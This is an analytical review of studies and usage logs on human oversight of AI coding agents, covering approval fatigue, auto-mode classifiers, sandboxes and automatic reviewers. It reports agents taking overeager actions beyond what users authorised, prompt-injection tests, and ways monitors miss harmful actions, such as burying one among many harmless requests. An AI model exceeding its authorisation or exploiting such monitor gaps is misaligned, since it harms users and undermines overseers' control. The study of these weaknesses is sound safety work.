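The experiments so far lasted a few hours at most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than a person can read, so the person starts approving by habit. Because the agent does the work, the person also gets less practice at it and knows less about the details. When a rare and serious error occurs, the person is less likely to notice it and less able to fix it.

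Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents could eventually make this worse. If a developer trains agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that hide the difficult parts. They present this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

The paper contains no new experiment, and little of its evidence comes from measuring how people supervise agents. Most of its evidence on agents comes from developers' accounts of their own work, including interviews with 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026). Its other evidence comes mainly from chatbots and older automation. For example, one study it cites found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is quite different from supervising an agent.

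Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so a supervisor who lost programming skill would probably catch fewer. But people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects than people who seldom did. This is slight evidence against the claim that using agents erodes programming skill, although the sample was only 36 people and keen programmers may also use agents more.

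Approval rates for agents' code have risen as reviewers gained experience, but *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) can't rule out that the code got better. A stronger test would randomly assign some developers to supervise agents for six months and others to write code themselves, then have both groups review the same code with planted defects. If the supervisors did as well as the others, Mitchell and colleagues would be wrong about lasting damage. Their advice to rotate staff and plant known errors would still make sense for the short-term lapses, for which the evidence is much stronger.

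### Adding a second checker

When one check is unreliable, the obvious response is to add another. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes the case for this with hazards in a laboratory. A person who spots 80% of hazards misses 20%, and an AI system that spots 60% misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard only

0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

or 8% of the time. Even a mediocre AI system would then cut the number of missed hazards by more than half.

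Independence fails if the same hazards are difficult for both. Suppose that 50 of 100 hazards are easy and both checkers spot all of them. Of the 50 hard ones, the person spots 30 and the AI system spots 10. Their overall rates are still 80% and 60%. But even if chance alone decides which hard hazards each one misses, both now miss

50 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 16

hazards, twice as many as the simple multiplication predicts. A company that set its workload by the 8% figure would therefore miss twice as many hazards as it expected.

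Checks also stop being independent if a person relaxes because someone or something else is checking. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others inspected boards that a robot had apparently checked already. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, while those with the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time looking, so those with the robot seem to have paid less attention.

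Suppose that such a robot misses 10% of all defects. If people missed 16% of those, as they did when working alone, 1.6% of all defects would get past both checks. If they missed 34%, as they did when working with the robot, 3.4% would. That is about twice the predicted rate, but still much lower than the 16% that one person misses alone.

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. In a later study by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were about as prone to it as people working alone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also reports that automation bias affects teams.

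How much a person can relax before the second check becomes useless depends on how good that check is. Call the share of problems a person catches alone h, the share the machine catches a, and the share of the machine's misses that the person catches h′. If the person acts on every alert, the pair does worse than the person alone when

h′ < 1 − (1 − h)/(1 − a)

With Radpour's figures, the person and the AI system together catch fewer hazards than the person alone if the person catches less than 50% of what the AI system misses. If the AI system caught only 10% of hazards, the person would need to catch 78% of the rest, so almost any relaxation would cancel the benefit. If it caught 90%, the pair would do better than the person alone even if the person stopped looking. Relaxing is therefore most likely to reduce the number of hazards caught when the added safeguard is weak.

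Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to an AI system, but expects them to stay largely independent when the system only advises or audits. Cymek and colleagues' results with a robot that also only checked count against this. To test the claim, a company would need to measure how many problems people catch among those the machine has missed, not how well they catch errors when working without a machine. Dissanayake and colleagues' 39% is such a measurement, since every silent defect had already passed the tests.

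### Whether a safeguard makes people delegate more

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied the decision to hand over work, whereas the experiments on checking start after that decision. Participants predicted students' test scores and could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect statistical model. They were much more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Whether they could adjust them by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentile points made little difference.

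This is good evidence for the first claim, that safeguards lead people to delegate more, if we count the power to adjust a forecast as a safeguard. People seemed to want some control but cared little about how much. A deployer with the same attitude could grant an agent wide autonomy because it has a pause button, even if nobody will be awake to press it.

People who could adjust the model relied on it more, and this made their forecasts more accurate because the model was better at forecasting than they were. If the model had been worse than its users, relying on it more would have made their forecasts less accurate.

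Labels and explanations can have a similar effect. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found in a survey experiment that labels made people trust AI systems more and made them more willing to use them, especially when the stakes were high. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019), users of a nutrition app who got explanations containing no information seemed to trust the app about as much as users who got real explanations, although the study had only 30 participants.

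The promise of human review can also make people more willing to accept AI. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people resisted medical care provided by an AI system, but not when the system only supported a human's decision. Participants had no evidence that the human would catch the system's mistakes, so the result fits Ben Green's theory that human oversight makes flawed algorithms acceptable. But like the studies of labels and explanations, this one measured attitudes and hypothetical choices, whereas a company's decision to deploy an agent also involves money, competition and legal concerns.

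### An experiment with three permission systems

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with a setup closer to real agents, in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, were "overreach", meaning they went beyond the assigned task.

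One group had to approve or refuse every action. For another group, an AI model had already let routine actions through and sent people only the rest. People in the last group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Average per person | Approve everything | AI model filters | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
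| Approval prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach actions carried out, of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Time spent supervising, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The AI model flagged all seven overreach actions, but people then approved 46% of them, so the system stopped just over half of the overreach. A company that reported only the model's 100% detection rate would leave this out. Fewer prompts also didn't make people more selective, since the small difference between 40% and 46% could easily be chance.

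Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and usually said yes when asked. Part of the high approval rate comes from who received the prompts. Someone who had chosen "never" for spending wasn't asked about the lounge pass, so the people who were asked may have been more permissive. But this can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreach in this group went ahead even counting the actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically. Yan had added extra people to the group partway through, but the result was similar among those assigned at random.

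This could be risk compensation, if people who had set up a protection felt free to approve more. But they later reported feeling no more in control than the other groups did, which gives that explanation little support. Perhaps prompts seemed more legitimate when people's own rules had triggered them. To separate these explanations from the effect of who sees the prompts, Yan could have people set rules and then ask them about every action anyway. If they still approved more than people who had set no rules, setting the rules must have caused the difference.

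Overreach is also only a rough measure of harm. The action people approved most often was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. Permanently deleting a work document is more serious, and 35% to 59% of those asked about it approved, depending on the group.

Yan's session was too short to test what happens when prompts pile up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Asking this reviewer about every action let 57% of dangerous actions through, while asking about only 64% of actions let through 42%. An attacker could also hide a harmful action behind 50 harmless ones. A guard that sends 88% of harmless actions for review would make the harmful one the reviewer's 45th request, by which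 time the chance of a mistake is

0.02 × (45 − 25) = 40%

A guard that sends the reviewer only 26% of harmless actions would keep them alert enough to catch a harmful one. These results depend on the assumed decline in reliability, which Turan didn't measure in real people. If real reviewers were as careful with their hundredth request as with their first, sending them every action would be safer.

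### The experiment that is still needed

None of these experiments gave some people an AI agent with a safeguard and others an agent without one, let them choose how much autonomy to grant, and then counted the harm. Dietvorst and colleagues came closest. They varied how much control people had and measured both their reliance on the model and the accuracy of the results, but the model produced forecasts and couldn't take harmful actions. Yan counted an agent's unwanted actions, but every group had some safeguard, and participants couldn't choose to give the agent more work or let it run unattended for longer.

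A researcher could combine the two designs. Half of the participants would get a monitor that stops 70% of harmful actions, and everyone would choose the agent's permissions and how long it runs alone. The researcher would plant harmful actions throughout, including some of a kind the monitor doesn't examine. If participants with the monitor granted no more autonomy than the others, the first claim would fail in that setting. If they granted more, the number of harmful actions that got through would show how much of the monitor's benefit the extra autonomy had offset. Telling another group that the same monitor stops 90% would show how much extra harm comes from overestimating its coverage.

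## Usage logs from coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents can observe choices that laboratory participants were not given. Their logs cover millions of real tasks and record when users let an agent work without asking for approval, how long it runs and when somebody interrupts it. But nobody planted errors in these tasks, so the logs seldom show how many harmful actions got through. Users also chose their own safeguards, which makes it hard to tell what effect any safeguard had.

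### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sets of records. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from the service other companies use to build agents on Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sessions. The second set came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, though almost all of them involve software engineering. To protect users' privacy, Claude classified the records, and staff could not inspect the underlying data to check the classifications.

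| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | under 25 minutes (October 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 67% (complex tasks) | 87% (simplest tasks) |

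A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The third row covers only the longest turn in every thousand. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January, as many new users arrived.

The first two rows partly compare different people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet.

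About 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But customers may also review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic can't see. Neither figure measures coverage, since an agent with a poor safeguard counts the same as one with a good safeguard. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. To test whether autonomy exceeded coverage, we would need to know what, if anything, protected people from harm in those 8,000 cases.

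Similar records appear in *AI Agent Autonomy*, a newsletter from the analytics company Jellyfish. In Jellyfish's data, people were involved for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest Claude Code turns, compared with 9% of short ones. But Jellyfish counts a turn as over when a person steps in, so long turns are almost bound to have little supervision. Length is also a poor guide to how much an agent does, because some of the longest runs consisted mainly of waiting for tests and other automated processes to finish.

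### Active monitoring or growing trust

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also thinks models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models probably don't fully explain the growth. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

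This evidence for an overhang is about capability, not safeguards. Anthropic cites an estimate from the testing organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. It fails the other half of the time, and whether someone can safely leave it alone depends on what those failures could damage.

The same figures are also consistent with people's trust growing faster than their checking. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that those who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often.

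Counting interruptions per turn can also hide a decline in supervision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, the interruption rates would work out as follows:

5 interruptions / (100 turns × 5 actions) = 1.0 per 100 actions

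9 interruptions / (100 turns × 12 actions) = 0.75 per 100 actions

Experienced users would then interrupt more turns but fewer actions. The illustration is rough because the second study rated people's knowledge of the task, not how long they had used Claude Code.

That study also suggests a harmless reason for longer runs. People who know their subject can give clearer instructions, so Claude can do more before it needs help. Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise reached verified success 28 to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. The stakes may also have risen, since the share of sessions spent operating software, for example deploying or configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026.

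To tell active monitoring from misplaced trust, Anthropic could insert harmless but clearly unauthorised actions into volunteers' normal work and record whether they stopped each action before it finished. If experienced users who auto-approve everything stopped as many as users who approve each step, Anthropic's explanation would be well supported. If they stopped far fewer, their interruptions would be a poor substitute for approval. Existing logs could help if they recorded whether the session was on screen when a harmful action ran, and whether anyone read the changes before using them.

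Anthropic's later *How we contain Claude across products* warns that supervising by interruption depends on users noticing when an agent goes off track, which becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

### Approval fatigue

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude proposed.

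A high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and OpenAI counts this as a sign of usability. To detect fatigue, we need to know how people respond to dangerous prompts.

Anthropic gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in a special test environment. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share of testers who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

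Turan's simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then got steadily worse. The simulation got the direction of change right but made the reviewer far too accurate at the start. If real users resemble these testers, cutting the number of prompts might raise their catch rate from 5% to 17%, still a very weak safeguard. But the testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked about every action refused 60% of the overreach. The human catch rate clearly depends on the setting, so 13.6% shouldn't be treated as a constant.

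Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about 43% of active command-line users had rules that let Claude run programs such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Another 5% had explicitly allowed every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass" mode, which skips nearly all prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damaged files and found that auto-approval contributed to 80 of them.

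Some designs would give coding agents more autonomy when users approve most of their actions, even if those approvals are habitual. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns from its user's decisions when to ask. Its evaluation assigned a preference for fewer check-ins to simulated users who approved at least 90% of actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a practitioner's similar rule, which lets an agent perform a type of action alone once about 95% of those actions have been approved without changes, unless the action is irreversible or could do widespread damage. Claude Code's 97% approval rate would pass both thresholds. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A safer rule would count people's approvals as evidence only after they had caught planted errors.

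### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Nuro's engineer used for his overnight run, worked as follows in the version that Anthropic described in March 2026:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let Claude run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without review.
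3. A classifier, which is a second AI model, examines everything else. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the same action more carefully and makes the final decision.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks a person. If nobody is there to ask, the session ends.

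The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to influence its decision. A separate check looks for hidden instructions from attackers in web pages and other material that Claude reads.

Anthropic reports that the first stage alone missed 6.6% of real "overeager" actions, meaning ones that went beyond what the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed actions in return for fewer interruptions, which is probably necessary if people are going to leave the feature on.

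In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, allowing only for sampling error. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. If the classifier and the employees tend to overlook the same things, the classifier's real miss rate is higher.

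Auto mode reduces Claude's clarifying questions as well as users' approvals. In its February study, Anthropic described pauses for such questions as an important kind of oversight and reported that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask, unless the user's instructions rely on clarifying questions.

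### Who gains by switching

Anthropic concedes that auto mode may not help careful reviewers, so its net effect depends on who switches. Suppose that agents attempt 100 harmful actions for each type of user. The table is based on the 17% miss rate and the assumption that careful reviewers catch 95%. For the last column, suppose also that 20% of the harmful actions are project edits, which the classifier doesn't examine. The classifier then catches 0.80 × 0.83, or about 66%, of all the harmful actions.

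| User before switching | Harmful actions before | After, if the classifier examines all | After, if it examines 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped all prompts | 100 | 17 | 34 |
| Approved like the paid testers | 86 | 17 | 34 |
| Reviewed carefully | 5 | 17 | 34 |

If the people who switch are either careful reviewers or skippers, total harm falls only when the share of skippers is greater than

(m − r)/(1 − r)

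where m is the share of harmful actions that get past auto mode and r is the share that careful reviewers miss. With 17% getting past auto mode, skippers must make up at least 13% of those who switch. With 34%, they must make up about 30%. This assumes that careful reviewers don't catch the bad edits later, which some of them would.

The August change of default affected these groups differently. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already set another default, in which case they might get a single prompt suggesting a change. Skippers who had made bypass mode their default could keep using it, while people who had never changed the manual setting were switched to auto mode. In March, Anthropic had said that auto mode was meant mainly for the skippers.

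Whether the change reduced harm therefore depends largely on how well people had been reviewing under the manual setting. If 25 of every 100 harmful attempts occurred with skippers, 65 with people who reviewed like the testers and 10 with careful reviewers, about 82 would get through before the switch and 34 after it. Only the skippers' share has any basis in the logs, and it is a share of sessions, not of harmful attempts. But the careful group would have to be much larger for the switch to let more harmful attempts through.

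People may also do more work in auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies submit about 25% more proposed code changes. If harmful attempts rose by the same proportion, 42 would get through instead of 34, and the extra 8 would offset about 17% of the expected benefit of 48. But more productive teams may have adopted auto mode first, so it may not have caused the extra work. The 25% figure also doesn't show whether people gave agents more sensitive tasks or wider access, which could increase harm much more than the amount of code suggests.

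Anthropic tried to measure harm directly by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that auto mode had less harm overall, because the pipeline may have flagged a larger share of auto mode sessions. For example, if it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the flagging rates and check a sample of unflagged sessions.

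Later tests found miss rates below 17%, but on different kinds of cases. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, and improvements made in response cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure doesn't describe real work. Until Anthropic repeats the March test on a larger set of real actions, we can't tell how much the miss rate in ordinary use has fallen.

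### Sandboxes and other automatic reviewers

Anthropic had already added a sandbox to Claude Code, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. Inside the sandbox, Claude can read files and change the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Unlike the auto mode classifier, a sandbox doesn't have to judge whether an action is harmful. But it can't protect the files that the agent needs to edit, and data could escape through any outside connection it permits.

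Counts of permission prompts from different products are hard to compare because the products prompt users under different conditions. As *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) explains, Claude Code's manual mode and a restricted mode of Google's Gemini CLI prompt the user about each action. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode prompt the user only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary.

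OpenAI introduced an automatic reviewer for those boundary requests in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have gone to people under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

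OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions in tests that used artificial cases. Anthropic's classifier also did better on artificial cases, missing 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data, than on real overeager actions, so the published figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is more reliable. OpenAI's reviewer also never checks actions inside the sandbox, where most of them take place.

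An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products for Anthropic in July 2026 by hiding malicious instructions in material that the agents read. With full access, Codex carried out 19.03% of the attacks without its reviewer and 5.83% with it, so the reviewer stopped roughly 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but the newest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% without it, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode added. OpenAI soon released a new version of its reviewer, which might do better.

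OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate about what Codex can request, since the sandbox boundary hasn't moved. But Codex can now cross that boundary without a person's approval, so it has more autonomy. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer gives OpenAI more confidence in running long tasks without a person overseeing them in real time. By late April, most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed, went through Auto-review.

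### What the safeguard caused

Companies sometimes say outright that safeguards led them to give AI more autonomy. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had since become routine. It also wrote that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight". This is direct evidence for the first claim, that safeguards lead deployers to grant more autonomy. But Anthropic also credits better model training, and adds that companies now give up more by not using agents. We therefore can't tell from its account how much access it would have granted without the safeguards.

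In the February figures, the longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026. Auto mode can't have caused that increase, because it launched in March. If turns grew by a similar amount after March, the causes of the earlier increase might still be responsible.

Customers received auto mode at different times, which could help separate these causes, much as Cohen and Einav used seat-belt laws passed in different years. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it first for the Team plan, with business and developer accounts to follow. The default then changed for some plans before others. But large companies differ from individual subscribers, and their administrators can decide when to adopt the feature. New models also arrived during the same months and may have affected some customers more than others.

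A company could get much better evidence by randomizing the order in which teams switch to an automatic reviewer. OpenAI (2026) describes settings that let administrators test different configurations on different teams. Suppose a company has 40 teams, all using the same model, and switches ten more of them, chosen at random, every four weeks. At the start, each developer runs four sessions a day. After four weeks, developers in the first ten teams run six, and those still waiting run five. Comparing the first ten teams before and after the switch would suggest that the reviewer added two sessions per developer, but one of those would have happened anyway, since developers in the waiting teams also added one.

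Turn length would be a poor measure in this experiment. Auto mode encourages Claude to ask fewer questions, and a question ends a turn, so turns would get longer even if nobody decided to trust Claude more. The company should measure the choices people make themselves: which tasks they assign, what access they grant, how many agents they leave running overnight, and how much code they accept without reading it. If these stayed the same in the teams that switched and the teams still waiting, the first claim would fail at that company.

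To measure the offset, the company could also run the classifier on the waiting teams' agents without blocking anything, and record what it would have blocked. Suppose these agents attempt 100 harmful actions a month, of which people stop 20 and the classifier would have stopped 75. If nobody changed their behaviour, switching should reduce the harmful actions that get through from 80 to 25. If 36 get through in the teams that have switched, changed behaviour has cancelled 11 of the expected reduction of 55, or 20%.

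Reviewers who don't know which teams have switched would need to count the harmful actions in a random sample of all actions, including project edits that the classifier skips. Serious harm is rare, so the company would probably also have to count smaller oversteps, which seem common enough to study. Vorwerck describes an analysis in which a team at the software company Gusto found that auto mode had blocked an action in about 10% of the team's session transcripts, though some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

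Anthropic could run a simpler version on its own customers. It asks some users once whether they want to make auto mode their default. If it chose at random who saw that question first, it could compare everyone who had been asked, whatever their answer, with everyone who hadn't been asked yet. The people who accept may be unusually trusting, but both groups would have about the same number of such people.

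## Surveys and interviews with people who deploy agents

Usage logs can show that someone turned on automatic approval, but not why. Researchers can ask people for their reasons in surveys and interviews, and the answers are directly relevant to whether safeguards lead people to give agents more autonomy. But people don't always do what they say they would, and they can't report an agent's harmful action if they never noticed it.

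### What would make developers grant more autonomy

*From Delegation to Action Approval*, by Yinan Wu and colleagues, reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Of these, 124 were recruited through social media and referrals, and 79 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half used agents every day. Respondents answered open questions about what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy and what one thing they would fix or add.

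| What developers asked for | All 175 answers about autonomy | 90 people who answered both: autonomy | Same 90 people: one improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | 66% | 64% | 61% |
| Observable agents, which show what they do and why | 35% | 28% | 14% |
| Bounded agents, with limits on what they can reach | 34% | 32% | 12% |
| Reversible actions | 19% | 13% | 9% |

In 59% of the answers about autonomy, people asked for safeguards that make agents bounded, observable or reversible, such as a sandbox, an audit trail or a way to undo changes. The same 90 people mentioned limits more than twice as often when asked about autonomy as when asked about improvements in general. They mentioned reliability about equally often in both cases. The question about improvements let them name only one, which may explain some of the difference in how often they mentioned limits.

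These answers support the first claim, that safeguards lead deployers to grant more autonomy, but they show only what people say they would do. They give no evidence on the second claim, that the autonomy exceeds what the safeguards cover, because nobody asked how much autonomy people would grant or how many harmful actions the safeguards would stop. For example, a developer who can undo every file change might reasonably let an agent edit a whole project, but might also let it email customers, which the undo function doesn't cover.

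For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% when safeguards constrained risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention.

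Supervising an agent less closely inside a sandbox can be a warranted extension of its autonomy, but the agent can still do damage within the sandbox. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

Developers' reported behavior fits the first claim less well than their stated intentions do. Wu and colleagues compared the safeguards people used with the autonomy they granted in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. None of the 110 combinations showed a statistically significant relationship. If safeguards had a strong effect, people who used them should have granted noticeably more autonomy. An effect could still be hidden if cautious people both add more safeguards and delegate less. But the study also found no sign that developers who granted more autonomy used more safeguards to match.

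### Careful with code, less careful with actions

About half of Wu's respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% did, and the difference could be due to chance.

Reviewing code can't replace reviewing actions, because some actions leave no trace in the code. If an agent copies a password file to an outside server while fixing a bug, the finished code may look perfect, and even a careful reviewer of that code would miss the theft. The share of people who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

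Among people aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who delegate more sensitive work may run into more problems, so the gap doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless. But it casts doubt on whether warnings alone will fix careless approval. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

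The link between greater autonomy and less careful approval in Wu's data has several possible explanations. Developers may stop reading requests once they get used to delegating, or delegate more because they are tired of reading requests. Someone who trusts agents might do both from the start. None of these is risk compensation unless a safeguard prompted the change. Approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it closely can be sensible, so the researchers treated it as a habit, not a mistake.

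Self-reports probably make people look more careful than they are. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's paid testers, given a real prompt containing a dangerous command, mostly approved it.

### Who grants autonomy, and for which work

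In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI in their work. Of the 8,000 people they emailed, 448 gave written answers that were complete and detailed enough to use. Three language models classified each answer by the most autonomy the developer would accept, and the researchers checked a sample.

In 74% of the 1,535 responses, the developer wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect. In another 10%, the developer would let the AI act unless someone vetoed it, and in 16%, with minimal human involvement. This reluctance is notable because Microsoft sells coding agents and encourages its staff to use AI. But the survey asked what role people wanted AI to play over the next one to three years, and a developer who prefers to approve everything may still turn off the approval prompts when a deadline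 approaches.

The answers suggest several reasons for granting autonomy that are unrelated to safeguards. Developers who were more comfortable with risk, or had more experience with AI, accepted more autonomy. Those with more demanding tasks were more willing to give up the final decision. One wrote that "there is simply too much work to do". That developer would probably want to give agents more autonomy with or without a monitor, as David Woods's law of stretched systems would predict.

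One result does suggest that safeguards affect how much autonomy developers accept. Developers accepted more autonomy for testing, code review and security work than for ordinary programming. Choudhuri and colleagues think this is because such work already includes checks, which make it seem less risky to let the AI act. They didn't test this explanation, and developers may accept more autonomy for testing because they find it dull.

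Both surveys suggest that autonomy depends more on the person than on the type of work. In Wu's data, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities for 2%. Choudhuri and colleagues explained about 7% of the variation using everything they measured, including the type of work, and 49% when they also included lasting differences between people.

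This is indirect evidence for the second claim. A monitor covers some tasks much better than others, so if developers matched autonomy to coverage, autonomy would vary a lot from task to task. But "testing" and "planning" are broad categories that each include both safe and dangerous tasks. Most of the variation in Wu's data came from something other than the developer or the activity, and some of it could reflect developers adjusting sensibly to individual tasks.

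### From watching to waiting

Interviews give a better idea of how people reason when they stop checking. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and a colleague, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the same company. The developers rarely watched agents at work. They reviewed the results afterwards, often reading the agent's plan as a record of what it had done or accepting passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

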